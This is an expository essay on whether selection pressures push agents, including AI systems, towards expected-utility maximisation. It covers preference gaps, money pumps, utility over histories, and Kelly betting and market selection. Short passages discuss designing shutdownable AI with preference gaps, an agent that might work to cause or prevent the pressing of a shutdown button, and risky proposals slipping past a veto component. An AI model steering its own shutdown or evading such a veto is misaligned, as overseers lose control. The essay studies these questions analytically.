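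Selection might still remove gaps by accident, and Thornley concedes that an agent has no obvious reason to protect them. An agent that prefers X to Y will resist any change that would make it choose Y, but an agent with a gap between X and Y doesn't mind coming to prefer one of them, since it would then make choices it already finds acceptable.

### Permitted choices and actual choices

Wentworth also objected to Petersen's claim that the gaps remain. In his view, an agent that follows Petersen's rule picks a plan at the outset and then acts as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan, so the rule completes the agent's preferences all at once at the start.

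The disagreement matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use gaps to build AI systems that allow people to shut them down, and researchers have since tried to train such gaps into models. A system with no preference between being shut down earlier and later, even when one option is slightly improved, would not give anything up to influence the timing. Wentworth feared that a system using Petersen's rule might settle on a plan in which someone presses the shutdown button, or one in which nobody does, and then work to make that happen. Petersen replied that his rule was only part of Thornley's design, which has further conditions to prevent this.

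Petersen's main reply was that one choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent that picks B from a set containing A, A+ and B may pick A+ when offered the same set again. If it were indifferent between A+ and B, it would prefer B+ to A+, so it would always pick B+ from a set containing A+, B and B+, whereas an agent with gaps will sometimes pick A+.

Wentworth is right that we can describe any single run of choices as a maximiser's, and selection based on only one run can't distinguish an agent that leaves some options unranked from a maximiser. But, as Petersen points out, we can't use that description to predict what the agent will do next time. If the claim about selection is meant to help us predict agents' behaviour in new situations, it needs more than a utility function fitted afterwards.

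### Gaps and gambles

Incomplete preferences lead to further difficulties when the agent compares lotteries. Caspar Hare described the best-known case in 2010. Francis and Gustafsson give a version in which you can't decide between being a lawyer and being a poet, and an extra dollar in salary doesn't settle the matter. You can choose between two gambles, in which a fair coin determines your career.

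| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Unsweetened | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet, $1 more | Lawyer, $1 more |

The sweetened gamble gives you the same chance of each career, plus a dollar. But however the coin lands, you won't prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome to the other's. If the coin lands heads, for example, you will be a poet with an extra dollar instead of a lawyer, and you have no preference between those.

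Francis and Gustafsson argue that you should take the dollar. Their argument uses transitivity, the sure-thing principle and a claim about coin tosses. The claim is that if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect you care about, you should be indifferent to which of the two goes with heads. They first prove that if you are indifferent both to how the coin assigns X and Y and to how it assigns Y and Z, you should also be indifferent to how it assigns X and Z.

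Some outcomes, such as drinking poison, are worse than both careers in every respect. If a coin flip decides between poison and law, you don't mind which side goes with which, and the same is true of poison and poetry. So you shouldn't mind which side goes with law and which with poetry, and you should be indifferent between the unsweetened gamble and the same gamble with heads and tails reversed. The sweetened gamble is better than the reversed one by a dollar whichever way the coin lands, so by transitivity it is also better than the unsweetened one.

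This objection applies only to one way of handling gaps. An agent that compares expected scores under several sets of weights will take the dollar, because every set of weights favours it. An agent that considers only how it would compare the results after the coin lands may turn down the dollar, and if it does so repeatedly, it will fall steadily behind an agent that takes it.

Lederman's objection applies to agents that do compare expected scores. Such an agent might like apples and oranges but have no settled rate of exchange between them. It has no preference between keeping what it has and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping what it has and trading two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between these trades gains one apple and one orange on average, so the agent will prefer the toss to keeping what it has. But the toss will result in one of the two trades, and the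 agent prefers neither of them to keeping what it has.

This violates Negative Dominance, an axiom Lederman proposes, which states that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Any sensible theory with complete preferences satisfies the axiom. Lederman proves that if an agent has preference gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with independence under otherwise plausible assumptions. He develops a consistent theory that keeps the gaps and gives up independence.

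Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They imagine a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the first job is better than that average in both respects, and it seems reasonable to prefer it to the toss. Yet you might not prefer it to either package in the toss.

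The difference matters over many rounds. Suppose the fruit owner has enough fruit to cover any losses and can take the coin toss 100 times. Taking it every time gives about a 99.9% chance of ending up with more apples and more oranges. Under Negative Dominance, the owner can accept all 100 tosses as a package, since some of the possible results are better than what the owner already has. But an owner who considers each toss separately will refuse them all. Selection for apples and oranges would then favour the agent that compares expected scores, even though that agent still leaves some options unranked.

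*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) offers a general argument against incomparability. It shows that if some outcomes are incomparable in value, Negative Dominance conflicts with a weak principle about groups of people, which says that a lottery is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. The paper also considers which of the two principles defenders of incomparability should give up. Its argument is about which outcomes are better, so it bears on what an agent ought to prefer, but it doesn't identify a loss that would cause selection to remove agents that leave some options unranked.

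### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley concluded from this that there are no coherence theorems, meaning that no theorem shows that an agent must either act as an expected-utility maximiser or be liable to follow dominated strategies. Writers on AI safety had been citing supposed coherence theorems for more than a decade, and he went through them one by one.

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey all start from axioms and don't mention losses. The physicist Richard Cox's theorem does something similar for degrees of belief. Dutch books constrain only beliefs, and the complete class theorem takes the agent's ranking of outcomes as given. Thornley added that Omohundro, in his argument from vulnerabilities, overlooked completeness and continuity, and confused preferences without cycles with transitive preferences.

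Thornley doesn't count the conclusions of money-pump arguments as theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions about how agents choose, such as the assumption that an agent won't follow Thornley's policy. This is partly a matter of labels, since we could include those assumptions in a theorem and prove the result. The argument would then be about whether real agents satisfy them.

One commenter proposed a proof of the missing theorem. A trader can charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each trade round the cycle. If the agent can't compare two goods, the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a cycle, since an agent with no preference won't object. The commenter concluded that this rules out both cycles and gaps in preferences, and that the complete class theorem then yields a coherence theorem.

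Thornley answered that an agent following his policy does object to a swap that would complete a losing cycle. The agent therefore continues to leave some options unranked, and the complete class theorem still doesn't apply to it, because no single utility function can supply the numbers the proof needs.

The commenter compared this to pointing at a rock, arguing that a rock can't follow a dominated strategy because it has no preferences, but that we can't learn anything from it about powerful agents. The commenter asked for an example of a system that steers the future effectively, can't be described as a maximiser, and isn't dominated. Thornley said that a rock is a bad comparison because we can describe it as indifferent between everything, which is a complete set of preferences. His own example was an agent as powerful as we like that prefers A to A− and can't compare either with B. This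 answers the challenge as a matter of logic, but it doesn't show that anyone has built such an agent or that one would arise without deliberate design.

Another commenter argued that Thornley had only replaced one assumption about preferences with several about foresight and memory, and that an agent with a single gap would be almost a maximiser anyway. Thornley accepted the first point but replied that an agent can have any number of gaps and may then behave quite differently from a maximiser. He also accepted that someone who built the most powerful agent they could, without understanding precisely how it worked, might well end up with something close to a maximiser. He was disputing the claim that a powerful agent that starts out with gaps is likely to close them because of money pumps.

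## Which bets, which outcomes and which selection process

Both sides in the dispute over gaps agreed about what the agent was choosing between, such as an egg or an album, or one pizza or another. With an animal, a firm or a trained AI system, we have to decide what counts as an outcome before we can tell whether its choices are consistent. The same behaviour can be inconsistent under one description of the outcomes and consistent under another. An agent's space of bets consists of the choices others can offer it and the outcomes its preferences range over.

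### Outcomes as whole histories

The traveller who paid $30 for each of three taxi rides ended up back in San Jose with $90 less. That is a pure loss if an outcome is just a city and a sum of money, but not necessarily if an outcome is everything that has happened to the traveller that day.

| History so far | Money left | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in San Jose | $90 | 0 |
| San Jose, San Francisco | $60 | 1 |
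| San Jose, San Francisco, Oakland | $30 | 2 |
| San Jose, San Francisco, Oakland, San Jose | $0 | 3 |

These are four different outcomes, and the traveller preferred each one to the one above it. The ranking has no cycle, and the utilities in the last column represent it. A tourist who wanted to see the Bay Area and sleep at home might rank the histories this way. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a similar case in which someone pays to fly to Paris and then to fly home, and isn't worried when the airline boasts of having used them as a money pump.

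We can't find out which description is right by watching the traveller for longer, because San Jose at the end of a second loop has a different history from San Jose at the end of the first. We could ask the traveller instead, which isn't possible when the agent is a bacterium.

In 2018 the AI-safety researcher Rohin Shah drew the general conclusion that any behaviour whatever maximises some utility function over histories. Take an agent's policy, meaning a rule that fixes its action after every possible history. Then give each action a score:

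u(h, a) = 1 if the policy picks action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy for ten steps scores 10, the highest possible score. Chance events don't change this, because the policy covers any history they produce.

The formula needs a small change if the agent can end the run early. Suppose the policy is to switch off at the third step, for a total of 3. An agent that did something else at that step would score 0 for it, but might then follow the policy for seven more steps and finish with 9. To prevent this, we score every step after the first departure as 0. The agent that departs at the third step now finishes with 2, so switching off is optimal again.

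Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the option labelled "A". Both maximise the expected value of some utility function of this kind, and nobody can exploit either, but neither seems to be pursuing anything.

None of this affects the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Given a fixed list of outcomes, such as sums of money, the Allais preferences still violate independence, but they don't if we treat "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". Whether an agent satisfies the axioms therefore depends on both its choices and how we describe the outcomes. If we put no limit on the description, any behaviour can count as expected-utility maximisation.

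One remedy is to define utility over snapshots of the world, ignoring how the world got there. This makes the traveller's loop inconsistent again, but it does the same to some reasonable concerns. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that a desire to keep a promise is hard to express this way. The mother who wanted a fair coin toss to decide which child got the treat would also look confused. The same paper illustrates the opposite problem, which arises when utility can depend on the whole history. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, their choices fit a utility function that values an apple above an orange, but they also fit one that assigns a value of 1 to that exact sequence of purchases. Only the first helps us predict what the person will buy next.

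Defenders of the selection argument reply that the selection process determines which outcomes matter. Training and evolution select for later results, such as points won or offspring raised, so they would soon eliminate an agent that valued going in circles for its own sake. This is a good reply wherever we know what the process selects for. But the limit on which outcomes count then comes from a fact about the process rather than from the theorem. Shah accepts arguments of this kind. He thinks people are likely to build AI systems that pursue goals, and he objected only to deriving that conclusion from the theorem.

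### Grace's reply

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a response to Shah, accepts his argument as technically sound but says it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Grace argues for such a connection at length. Like Shah, she uses "goal-directed" roughly to mean behaviour that intuitively looks aimed at something, such as acting in similar ways across situations and accumulating resources.

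She grants that consistency rules out no behaviour, but it can still make some behaviour more likely. Inventing a utility function to fit an agent doesn't make the agent consistent, because consistency depends on what the agent actually wants. She compares two parked cars. The couple in the first are enjoying each other's company, while the couple in the second can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. We expect the second car to drive off once its couple settle their argument.

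Her more realistic example is a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. The assistant may have preferred exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it values both a good membership and its owner's money, and only weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and an assistant that doesn't waste money has a competitive advantage over it.

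Grace expects this kind of reform to leave an agent much as it was, with fewer conflicts. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a single rate, such as twelve, and is unlikely to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. She also expects a less wasteful agent to pursue its ends more forcefully, much as a company gets further under one chief executive than under three who take turns and reverse one another's policies. If both guesses are right, reform will usually make agents more goal-directed and will rarely produce a robot that values twitching for its own sake.

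The weak point is the appeal to what the agent actually wants. The gym example is persuasive largely because we already know what such an assistant is for. Richard Ngo, another AI-safety researcher, objected that Grace doesn't explain what these inner preferences are. Her closest attempt, in a footnote, relies on tendencies to behave in certain ways, which raises Shah's problem again. Ngo compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people also die from too much damage, but it would be a mistake to design an artificial liver to maximise its health points.

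In his response, Shah agreed that an agent which already cares about fairly simple things will tend to pursue them more consistently. His argument was about the earlier step from being intelligent to caring about anything. Grace largely accepted this distinction and said the force probably doesn't exist for things with no goals at all.

Even an agent with goals may not become coherent. Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives a rough list of conditions that must hold before a possible loss leads an agent to change without outside help.

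1. The agent can detect the inconsistency.
2. The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to make it a priority.
3. The possibility of loss motivates the agent to become consistent.
4. The agent can alter its own preferences.

The third condition is not trivial. The traveller regarded every taxi ride as an improvement, and could therefore infer that losing $90 is good too. The cycle itself gives the traveller no reason to trust the dislike of losing money more than the preference for each ride.

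Grace makes a good case that agents face pressure to avoid losses, but becoming an expected-utility maximiser is only one way to respond to it. Several different rankings would end the taxi loop, and an agent that remembers its past options can avoid losses while keeping the cycle or gaps in its preferences. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and she notes that hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution haven't stopped people from making the Allais choices.

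### What the theorems assume about the bets

Wentworth points out that coherence theorems rely on assumptions that their usual statements leave out. The environment has to specify the bets in advance, some resource has to work like money, and the agent can't have relevant internal state that nobody can bet on. Financial trading fits these conditions most easily, but even there the last condition can fail.

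If the environment specifies the bets, the agent affects the world only by choosing among them and cares only about how they turn out. A chess program comes close to this, because it can only choose legal moves. We can ask whether its choices among chess positions are consistent, but those choices give us no reason to expect consistent preferences about money, electricity or its own survival, since it never makes choices about them.

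For most agents, the observer partly invents the list of bets. An offer can also change what the agent expects from the option. If a taxi driver seems suspiciously keen to go to Oakland, the traveller may wonder what is wrong with the ride. Refusing it then doesn't contradict yesterday's preference for Oakland, because the traveller has learned something since.

The money-like resource measures loss. On Wentworth's reading, an agent shows that it prefers X to Y by spending resources to get from Y to X. If it spends more to reach a state than it needed to, whatever the world turned out to be like, it has wasted resources and isn't an expected-utility maximiser. The agent needn't value the resource for its own sake, as long as it can exchange it for something it does value.

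Without such a resource, a cycle may not leave the agent worse off. If the taxis are free and the traveller has the whole day to fill, riding in circles wastes nothing the traveller wants. The measure also fails if the agent cares how it spends the resource. Someone who enjoys supporting taxi drivers gets something they value for the $90. And if there are two resources with no exchange rate between them, many apparent mistakes are no longer dominated. An animal that takes a long route home uses more energy than it needs to, but if the short route passes a predator, neither route is better for both energy and safety.

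Wentworth thinks it is often easy to identify a suitable resource in a particular system. A bacterium swimming in search of food has to use its energy efficiently, so he expects the theorems to make substantive predictions about it. If those predictions were wrong, we would learn something about bacteria or about how to improve the theorems. Shah agreed that the theorems have content in such cases, and both agreed that the assumption about resources needs its own defence. Wentworth hopes to derive it from the fact that very different goals often require the same means, but he says that this argument is not part of the theorems and has some difficult steps.

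The condition about internal state is the hardest to meet. Suppose a bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on a horse for 60 cents, receives a private message that the horse is lame, and sells the ticket for 50 cents. To an outsider who can't see the message, the bookmaker seems to have thrown away 10 cents. But the bookmaker did nothing wrong, since nobody could have known beforehand which way the news would move the price. If people could also bet on what the message would be, the bookmaker's prices for those bets would show that the change was consistent. Without such bets, the theorems may misclassify a good strategy.

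An agent's memory is another kind of internal state. The traveller who remembers the cities they passed up will accept a ride on one occasion and refuse the same ride on another, without losing anything. Such internal state also led Wentworth to his committee model of markets, and people and many AI systems trained to play games have it too. We could make the traveller's choices consistent by including the memory in the description of each outcome, but this brings us closer to describing outcomes as whole histories, and every agent is consistent under that description.

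### From an avoidable loss to selection

Even if the bets meet the theorems' assumptions, selection won't necessarily remove an agent with a dominated strategy. For that to happen, the agent has to encounter the losing bets, the variants tried have to include a better strategy, and the losses have to affect the score used for selection.

Omohundro's bird, which fought its reflection in a car bumper, illustrates the first requirement, because its ancestors never encountered bumpers. Bales makes a similar point about deliberate exploitation, which requires someone who knows the agent's preferences, wants to take advantage of them and has the means to do so. If an agent has circular preferences involving a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. Ordinary events can also lead an agent through a losing sequence without an exploiter, but they create pressure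 to fix only the inconsistencies they expose.

Selection can replace a strategy only if a better variant is available. Suppose an agent with circular preferences gains $10 a day from useful trades and loses $1 a day by trading in circles. If the only other variant refuses every trade and so earns nothing, selection will keep the circular trader, even though an equally skilled trader without circular preferences would do better than both. Wentworth explicitly assumes that the range of strategies is rich enough and that the selection process can find the ones that dominate.

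The third requirement fails if, for example, competition rewards only money and the loop leaves the traveller bored for an hour instead of $90 poorer.

An agent can meet all three requirements and still do better without consistency. Suppose its inconsistent preferences cost it 3 cents on one day in a hundred, or 0.03 cents a day on average. A check that would catch every such mistake costs 0.05 cents a day in time and energy. The agent with the check is 0.02 cents a day worse off, so a process that rewards average earnings will select against the check. The check would raise average earnings only if the losing bets came up more often than one day in sixty.

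If a single loss can ruin an agent, the size of that loss matters as well as the average. An agent that loses $3 on one day in 10,000 also loses 0.03 cents a day on average. But if it never has more than $2, the first such loss will ruin it, and over a long enough period an agent that pays for the check may be the only one left.

In the small-loss case, selection maximises earnings across the two designs, but the design it keeps still has inconsistent preferences. A selection process can therefore choose the best available agent by its own measure without producing one whose choices satisfy the axioms.

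### The costs of becoming a maximiser

Bales weighs the benefits and costs of consistency for AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, or more so. One argument for expecting such systems to be consistent is that developers, competition and the systems themselves will do a great deal to make them competent, and being exploitable makes a system less competent. Bales thinks this argument has some force but overstates the benefits of consistency. Most exploitation uses methods other than money pumps. Exploitative employers use economic power, fraudsters use false information, and skilled investors profit from knowing more than their trading partners. These methods also work on perfectly consistent agents, so an adversary who can't money-pump an agent can try one of them instead.

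Company boards provide some indirect evidence that competition can leave circular preferences in place. They face strong competition, yet many decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the board has circular preferences even though none of its members does. Bales offers this as suggestive rather than decisive. Majority voting may have survived because it has other advantages, or because boards rarely meet anyone who can exploit the cycle. Either way, the pressure to remove the cycle has been too weak to change how boards vote.

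Effort spent making an agent's preferences consistent can't go towards other improvements. A developer who wants an AI system to stop losing money might do better to teach it about the stock market. A less obvious drawback arises when an agent designs its own successor. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and breaks the cycle by making its successor prefer A to C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which the original agent considers a change for the worse.

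Maximising expected utility also takes computation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives selection against exploitable inconsistencies as one reason to expect agents that look like maximisers, but calls the classical theory's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback. An agent with ten options at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions. For some goals, but not all, there are shortcuts that avoid comparing every sequence.

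*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports a 2022 result by Camara. For certain simple classes of utility function, an agent can work out choices that satisfy the axioms in time that grows manageably with the size of the problem. For a large class of other utility functions it can't, and the agent must choose between approximating its goal and satisfying the axioms. Results like this rely on the usual assumption in computer science that solving some problems is far harder than checking their solutions.

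Consistency alone can be easy to achieve. A traveller who always stays in San Jose never makes an inconsistent choice. It is harder to be consistent while also doing well. Suppose one delivery firm uses a rough method that finds routes within 5% of the shortest but sometimes ranks the same two routes differently, and another uses a consistent rule that finds routes within 20% of the shortest. If fuel is the main expense, competition will favour the inconsistent firm.

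Intractability is still a problem if an agent only has to act as if it were maximising, because an agent whose choices always matched a maximiser's would have solved the intractable problem, whatever went on inside it. But Bales does not treat intractability as decisive. An agent can describe the world more coarsely, behave like a maximiser only in a limited range of situations, or use a method that comes close to the best choice most of the time. The argument counts against exact maximisation of complicated goals but leaves approximate maximisation possible.

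Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. Bales instead defends the weaker prediction that selection will push advanced AI systems towards approximately maximising expected utility, especially in situations that they are likely to encounter and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. Even if that is right, we could infer little about their behaviour without also narrowing down the possible utility functions, for the reason Shah gave. Bales suggests looking for constraints on these functions in current training methods, or in a tendency of successful agents to have simple goals.

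### Training that rewards obeying a rule

The arguments so far assume that inconsistency never improves an agent's score. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, describes agents whose training would reward a violation of the axioms. These agents obey an absolute rule, such as a ban on killing, and consider the value of the results only when the rule doesn't settle the choice. Almost any action carries some risk of killing someone, so they round very small expected violations of the rule down to zero.

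Barrington uses an example to show that such an agent can violate the sure-thing principle. A man who obeys this rule is pointing a revolver at a woman, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If it is the first chamber, pulling the trigger will kill her, but many other people will die if he doesn't pull it. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. The 1% risk of killing her is small enough to round to zero, so he should pull the trigger for the chance to save the others. But if he knew that the first chamber was loaded, the rule would forbid him to pull it, and if he knew that it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten her. He should therefore pull the trigger when he doesn't know whether the first chamber is loaded, even though he should refrain if he learns the answer, whatever it is.

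On a coherence argument, training should gradually remove this pattern, because the pattern sometimes produces worse results. Barrington replies that this depends on what the trainer rewards. Suppose a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. An ordinary training scheme rewards the system when the patient recovers and punishes it severely when the patient dies. Barrington's scheme punishes it for prescribing the drug even when the patient recovers, because the risk was unacceptable. A system that abandoned the rule would then lose reward. In a second design, one component proposes actions and another vetoes those that are too risky, so the first learns not to propose them.

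This is a sound objection to the claim that training always favours agents that maximise the value of results. It doesn't rule out a utility function that fits the trained system. A system that learns to maximise expected reward still counts as an expected-utility maximiser if we treat the risk it took as part of the outcome. The second design also depends on how well the vetoing component judges risk. If the other component can find harmful proposals that get past the veto, training may favour them.

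### Capability and the variety of choices

Defenders of the selection argument answer that the pressure should grow with capability. More capable agents act in more kinds of situation and face cleverer opponents, so they will encounter losing bets that a simpler agent never would. The check in the earlier example cost 0.05 cents a day and saved 0.03. If an agent faces twenty kinds of losing bet, each costing 3 cents on one day in a hundred, its inconsistencies cost it 0.6 cents a day. If one check catches them all for the same 0.05 cents, selection favours the check.

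This also answers a reader's objection to Grace's essay that reform may take a lot of effort, so an agent might just patch the particular money pump it keeps meeting. That works for one pump, but each new kind of pump needs another patch, and at some point a general solution takes less effort than all the separate patches combined.

However, checking preferences for consistency may take more work as agents become more capable. Ten options contain 120 sets of three that might form a preference cycle, and a thousand options contain more than 166 million. Bales suggests that more intelligent agents will also tend to draw finer distinctions, which gives them more preferences to keep consistent. And if an agent faces very varied situations, each one recurs less often, so selection has fewer opportunities to correct any particular mistake. Capability increases both the losses from inconsistency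 and the work needed to remove it, and the defenders' answer holds only if the losses grow faster.

A general solution also doesn't have to impose all the axioms. If the twenty kinds of bet are all money pumps that exploit gaps in the agent's preferences, Thornley's policy protects against them all, so a greater variety of such bets could favour that policy over complete preferences.

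## Models of markets: which traders keep their wealth

The selection argument fits financial markets better than most settings. Traders receive a steady stream of offers, and when they lose money on bad ones, they also lose influence over prices. Economists have worked out which traders keep their wealth in a range of model markets. A simple betting game shows why consistent preferences aren't enough to preserve wealth.

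In each round, a bettor can stake any share of her wealth on heads, using a coin that she knows lands heads with a probability of 0.6. The bets are at even money, so she gains her stake on heads and loses it on tails. Suppose she starts with $100 and sees 60 heads in 100 rounds. She ends with $749 if she stakes 20% of her wealth each time, but with $3.34 if she stakes half, even though every bet was in her favour.

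Staking more raises her expected wealth, which is the average over all the ways the coin could land. After 100 rounds it is about $5,000 if she stakes 20% each time, $1.4 million if she stakes half and $8.3 billion if she stakes everything. But if she stakes everything, the first tails ruins her, so the $8.3 billion comes entirely from the chance of 100 heads in a row, which is about one in 15 billion trillion. If she stakes everything each round and the game never ends, she goes bust with probability one.

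### The Kelly rule

Let f be the share she stakes. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and tails by 1 − f, so after n rounds with h heads, starting from W₀, she has

Wₙ = W₀ × (1 + f)ʰ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʰ.

Taking the logarithm of Wₙ/W₀ and dividing by n gives her average log growth per round. In the long run 60% of the tosses land heads, so this average approaches

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

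The growth rate g is about 0.020 when the trader stakes 20% of her wealth and −0.034 when she stakes half. If f is the share she stakes, growth is highest where the slope of g is zero, so 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f) and f = 0.2. For an even-money bet won with probability p, the share that maximises growth is 2p − 1.

This is the Kelly rule, named after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who published it in 1956. A bettor who always stakes a share of her wealth other than 20% will almost certainly end up with a vanishing fraction of what a Kelly bettor has. If she regularly stakes more than about 39%, her wealth will shrink in the long run. The same arithmetic applies to lineages of organisms, which also grow by multiplication.

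The Kelly bettor behaves as if she maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. The coherence argument doesn't favour logarithmic utility over any other, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't specify a utility function. Each bettor in the following table maximises the expected value of a different utility function.

| Utility of wealth W | Share staked | Log growth per round |
|---|---|---|
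| W | 100% | Certain ruin in the end |
| √W | 38% | 0.001 |
| ln W | 20% | 0.020 |
| −1/W | 10% | 0.015 |

All four are consistent, and no money pump works on any of them. But the third will eventually hold almost all the wealth. A bettor who stakes 15% out of habit, with no utility function in mind, has a growth rate of 0.019, which is higher than that of any of the four except the third.

The bettor who stakes everything wants the highest expected wealth, and no other plan gives her as much. She is making no mistake by her own standards, and her strategy is not dominated, but selection still removes her.

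### From fixed odds to market prices

The odds in a market depend on what other traders do, whereas a gambler may face fixed odds. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, summarises a 1992 result by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley that extends the Kelly rule to markets. If all traders save the same share of their wealth, those who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's outcomes eventually hold all the wealth. If no trader does this, the most prosperous traders need not be those who predict most accurately.

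Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, add that a trader with a rational portfolio rule can lose everything to traders whose rules no rational trader would use. Selection depends on the growth rate of a trader's share of wealth, and many rational rules don't maximise it.

In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that firms which fail to maximise their returns lose resources, so economists may treat the surviving firms as maximisers. Others extended the argument to investors, reasoning that good forecasters would grow rich and make prices more accurate. Blume and Easley called this idea the market selection hypothesis.

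Armen Alchian had made a similar but more careful argument three years before Friedman. He wrote that firms only have to do better than their actual competitors, and that "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Competition therefore can't select a maximiser if none of the competing firms is one.

Maximisers can also fail in markets where they are present. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which some firms do what their owners want and maximise the expected discounted value of the dividends they pay. Such a firm pays out everything above a certain level of reserves, so a long enough run of bad luck eventually bankrupts it. Firms that keep more in reserve have a chance of lasting forever.

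### Why accuracy matters and attitude to risk does not

In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley explain selection among investors with a market in two kinds of ticket. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if it rains the next day and the other pays $1 if it doesn't. The true chance of rain is always 0.6. Ruth believes this, while Sam believes it is 0.5. They start with equal wealth, have logarithmic utility and save the same share of their wealth.

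Each of them divides their savings between the tickets in proportion to their beliefs, so Ruth puts 60% into rain and 40% into no rain. This is the Kelly rule again, because at even odds, putting 60% on heads and 40% on tails has the same result as staking 20% on heads and keeping the rest.

The price of a rain ticket is the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it starts at 55 cents. Each rainy day multiplies the ratio of Ruth's wealth to Sam's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 100 days, 60 of them rainy, Ruth has about seven and a half times as much as Sam, and the price has risen to about 59 cents.

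A statistician who was unsure whether Ruth or Sam was right would revise the odds between them by the same factors, so the market price moves as if it were being updated by Bayes' rule. But if no trader has the right belief, the one whose belief is closest to the truth ends up with almost all the wealth, and the price stays wrong.

Sandroni modelled traders with other utility functions who choose how much to save, as did Blume and Easley (2006) in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* They found that in complete markets, where traders can bet on every event, survival depends only on patience and beliefs. Among equally patient traders, those with accurate beliefs drive out the rest, whatever their attitudes to risk.

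This result differs from the Kelly result, in which the logarithm beat every other utility function, because the traders now choose their savings as well as their bets. Let β be a trader's discount factor, a number below 1 that is higher for more patient traders, and let u′ be the extra utility from a little more consumption. The argument has four steps.

1. Trade continues until no exchange can benefit both sides. At that point, for every date t and every history of events up to then, the product βᵗ × (the trader's probability for that history) × u′(consumption) stands in a fixed ratio between any two traders.
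2. Suppose Ruth and Sam are equally patient. As the days pass, the probability that Sam gave to the actual history becomes tiny compared with the probability that Ruth gave to it.
3. To keep the ratio fixed, Sam's u′ must become enormous compared with Ruth's.
4. Ruth can't consume more than the total supply, so her u′ can't fall to zero. Sam's must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if his consumption shrinks to nothing.

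The shapes of their utility functions affect how quickly Sam's consumption shrinks, but not whether it does.

When the chances are the same every day, a single number determines who can survive:

survival index = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q).

The sum runs over the possible events, where p is the true probability of each event and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum measures the error in the trader's beliefs and is zero when they are accurate. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes.

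Sam's error is 0.020, equal to the Kelly growth rate, but he can offset it by being slightly more patient than Ruth. If his discount factor is 0.97 and hers is 0.95, his index is −0.0506 and hers is −0.0513. Because his index is higher, Ruth's share of wealth shrinks towards zero, and the price of a rain ticket settles at 50 cents. Blume and Easley (2006) note in *The Market Organism* that prices can stay wrong forever for this reason.

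Every trader in these models, including Ruth and Sam, is an expected-utility maximiser. Savage's axioms allow any forecasts, so Sam can satisfy them and still be wrong. The theorem therefore describes how competition selects among expected-utility maximisers, and it can't show that competition favours them over traders who aren't.

### When the accurate trader loses

The theorem requires complete markets, a limited number of traders, utilities that add up over time, and a total supply that neither grows without bound nor shrinks to nothing. Relaxing any of these conditions can change which traders survive.

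Blume and Easley's survey gives an example with incomplete markets, in which two traders can invest in only one asset. One knows that the asset doubles their money each period, while the other wrongly believes that it triples their money. They are equally patient and have the same utility function, which makes them save more when they expect a higher return. The accurate trader saves a quarter of their wealth each period, and the optimist saves three eighths. Both earn the true return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by half each period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 3% of the total after nine periods.

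The accurate trader would like to bet against the optimist's forecast, but no asset allows it. If one did, the optimist would eventually lose their wealth on those bets. Real markets don't let people bet on everything, so this failure may be common. Blume and Easley credit Sandroni with showing that accurate traders with logarithmic utility still have an advantage when markets are incomplete.

In 1991 J. Bradford De Long and three co-authors argued that overconfident traders could prosper as a group. Such traders take more risk and earn higher average returns. Most do badly, but a lucky few might do well enough to make up for the others. Blume and Easley object that the argument depends on having infinitely many traders. In the coin game, if infinitely many bettors staked everything on separate coins, their average wealth would grow by 20% a round forever. But out of a million bettors, only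 about one would have any money left after 27 rounds, and soon none would.

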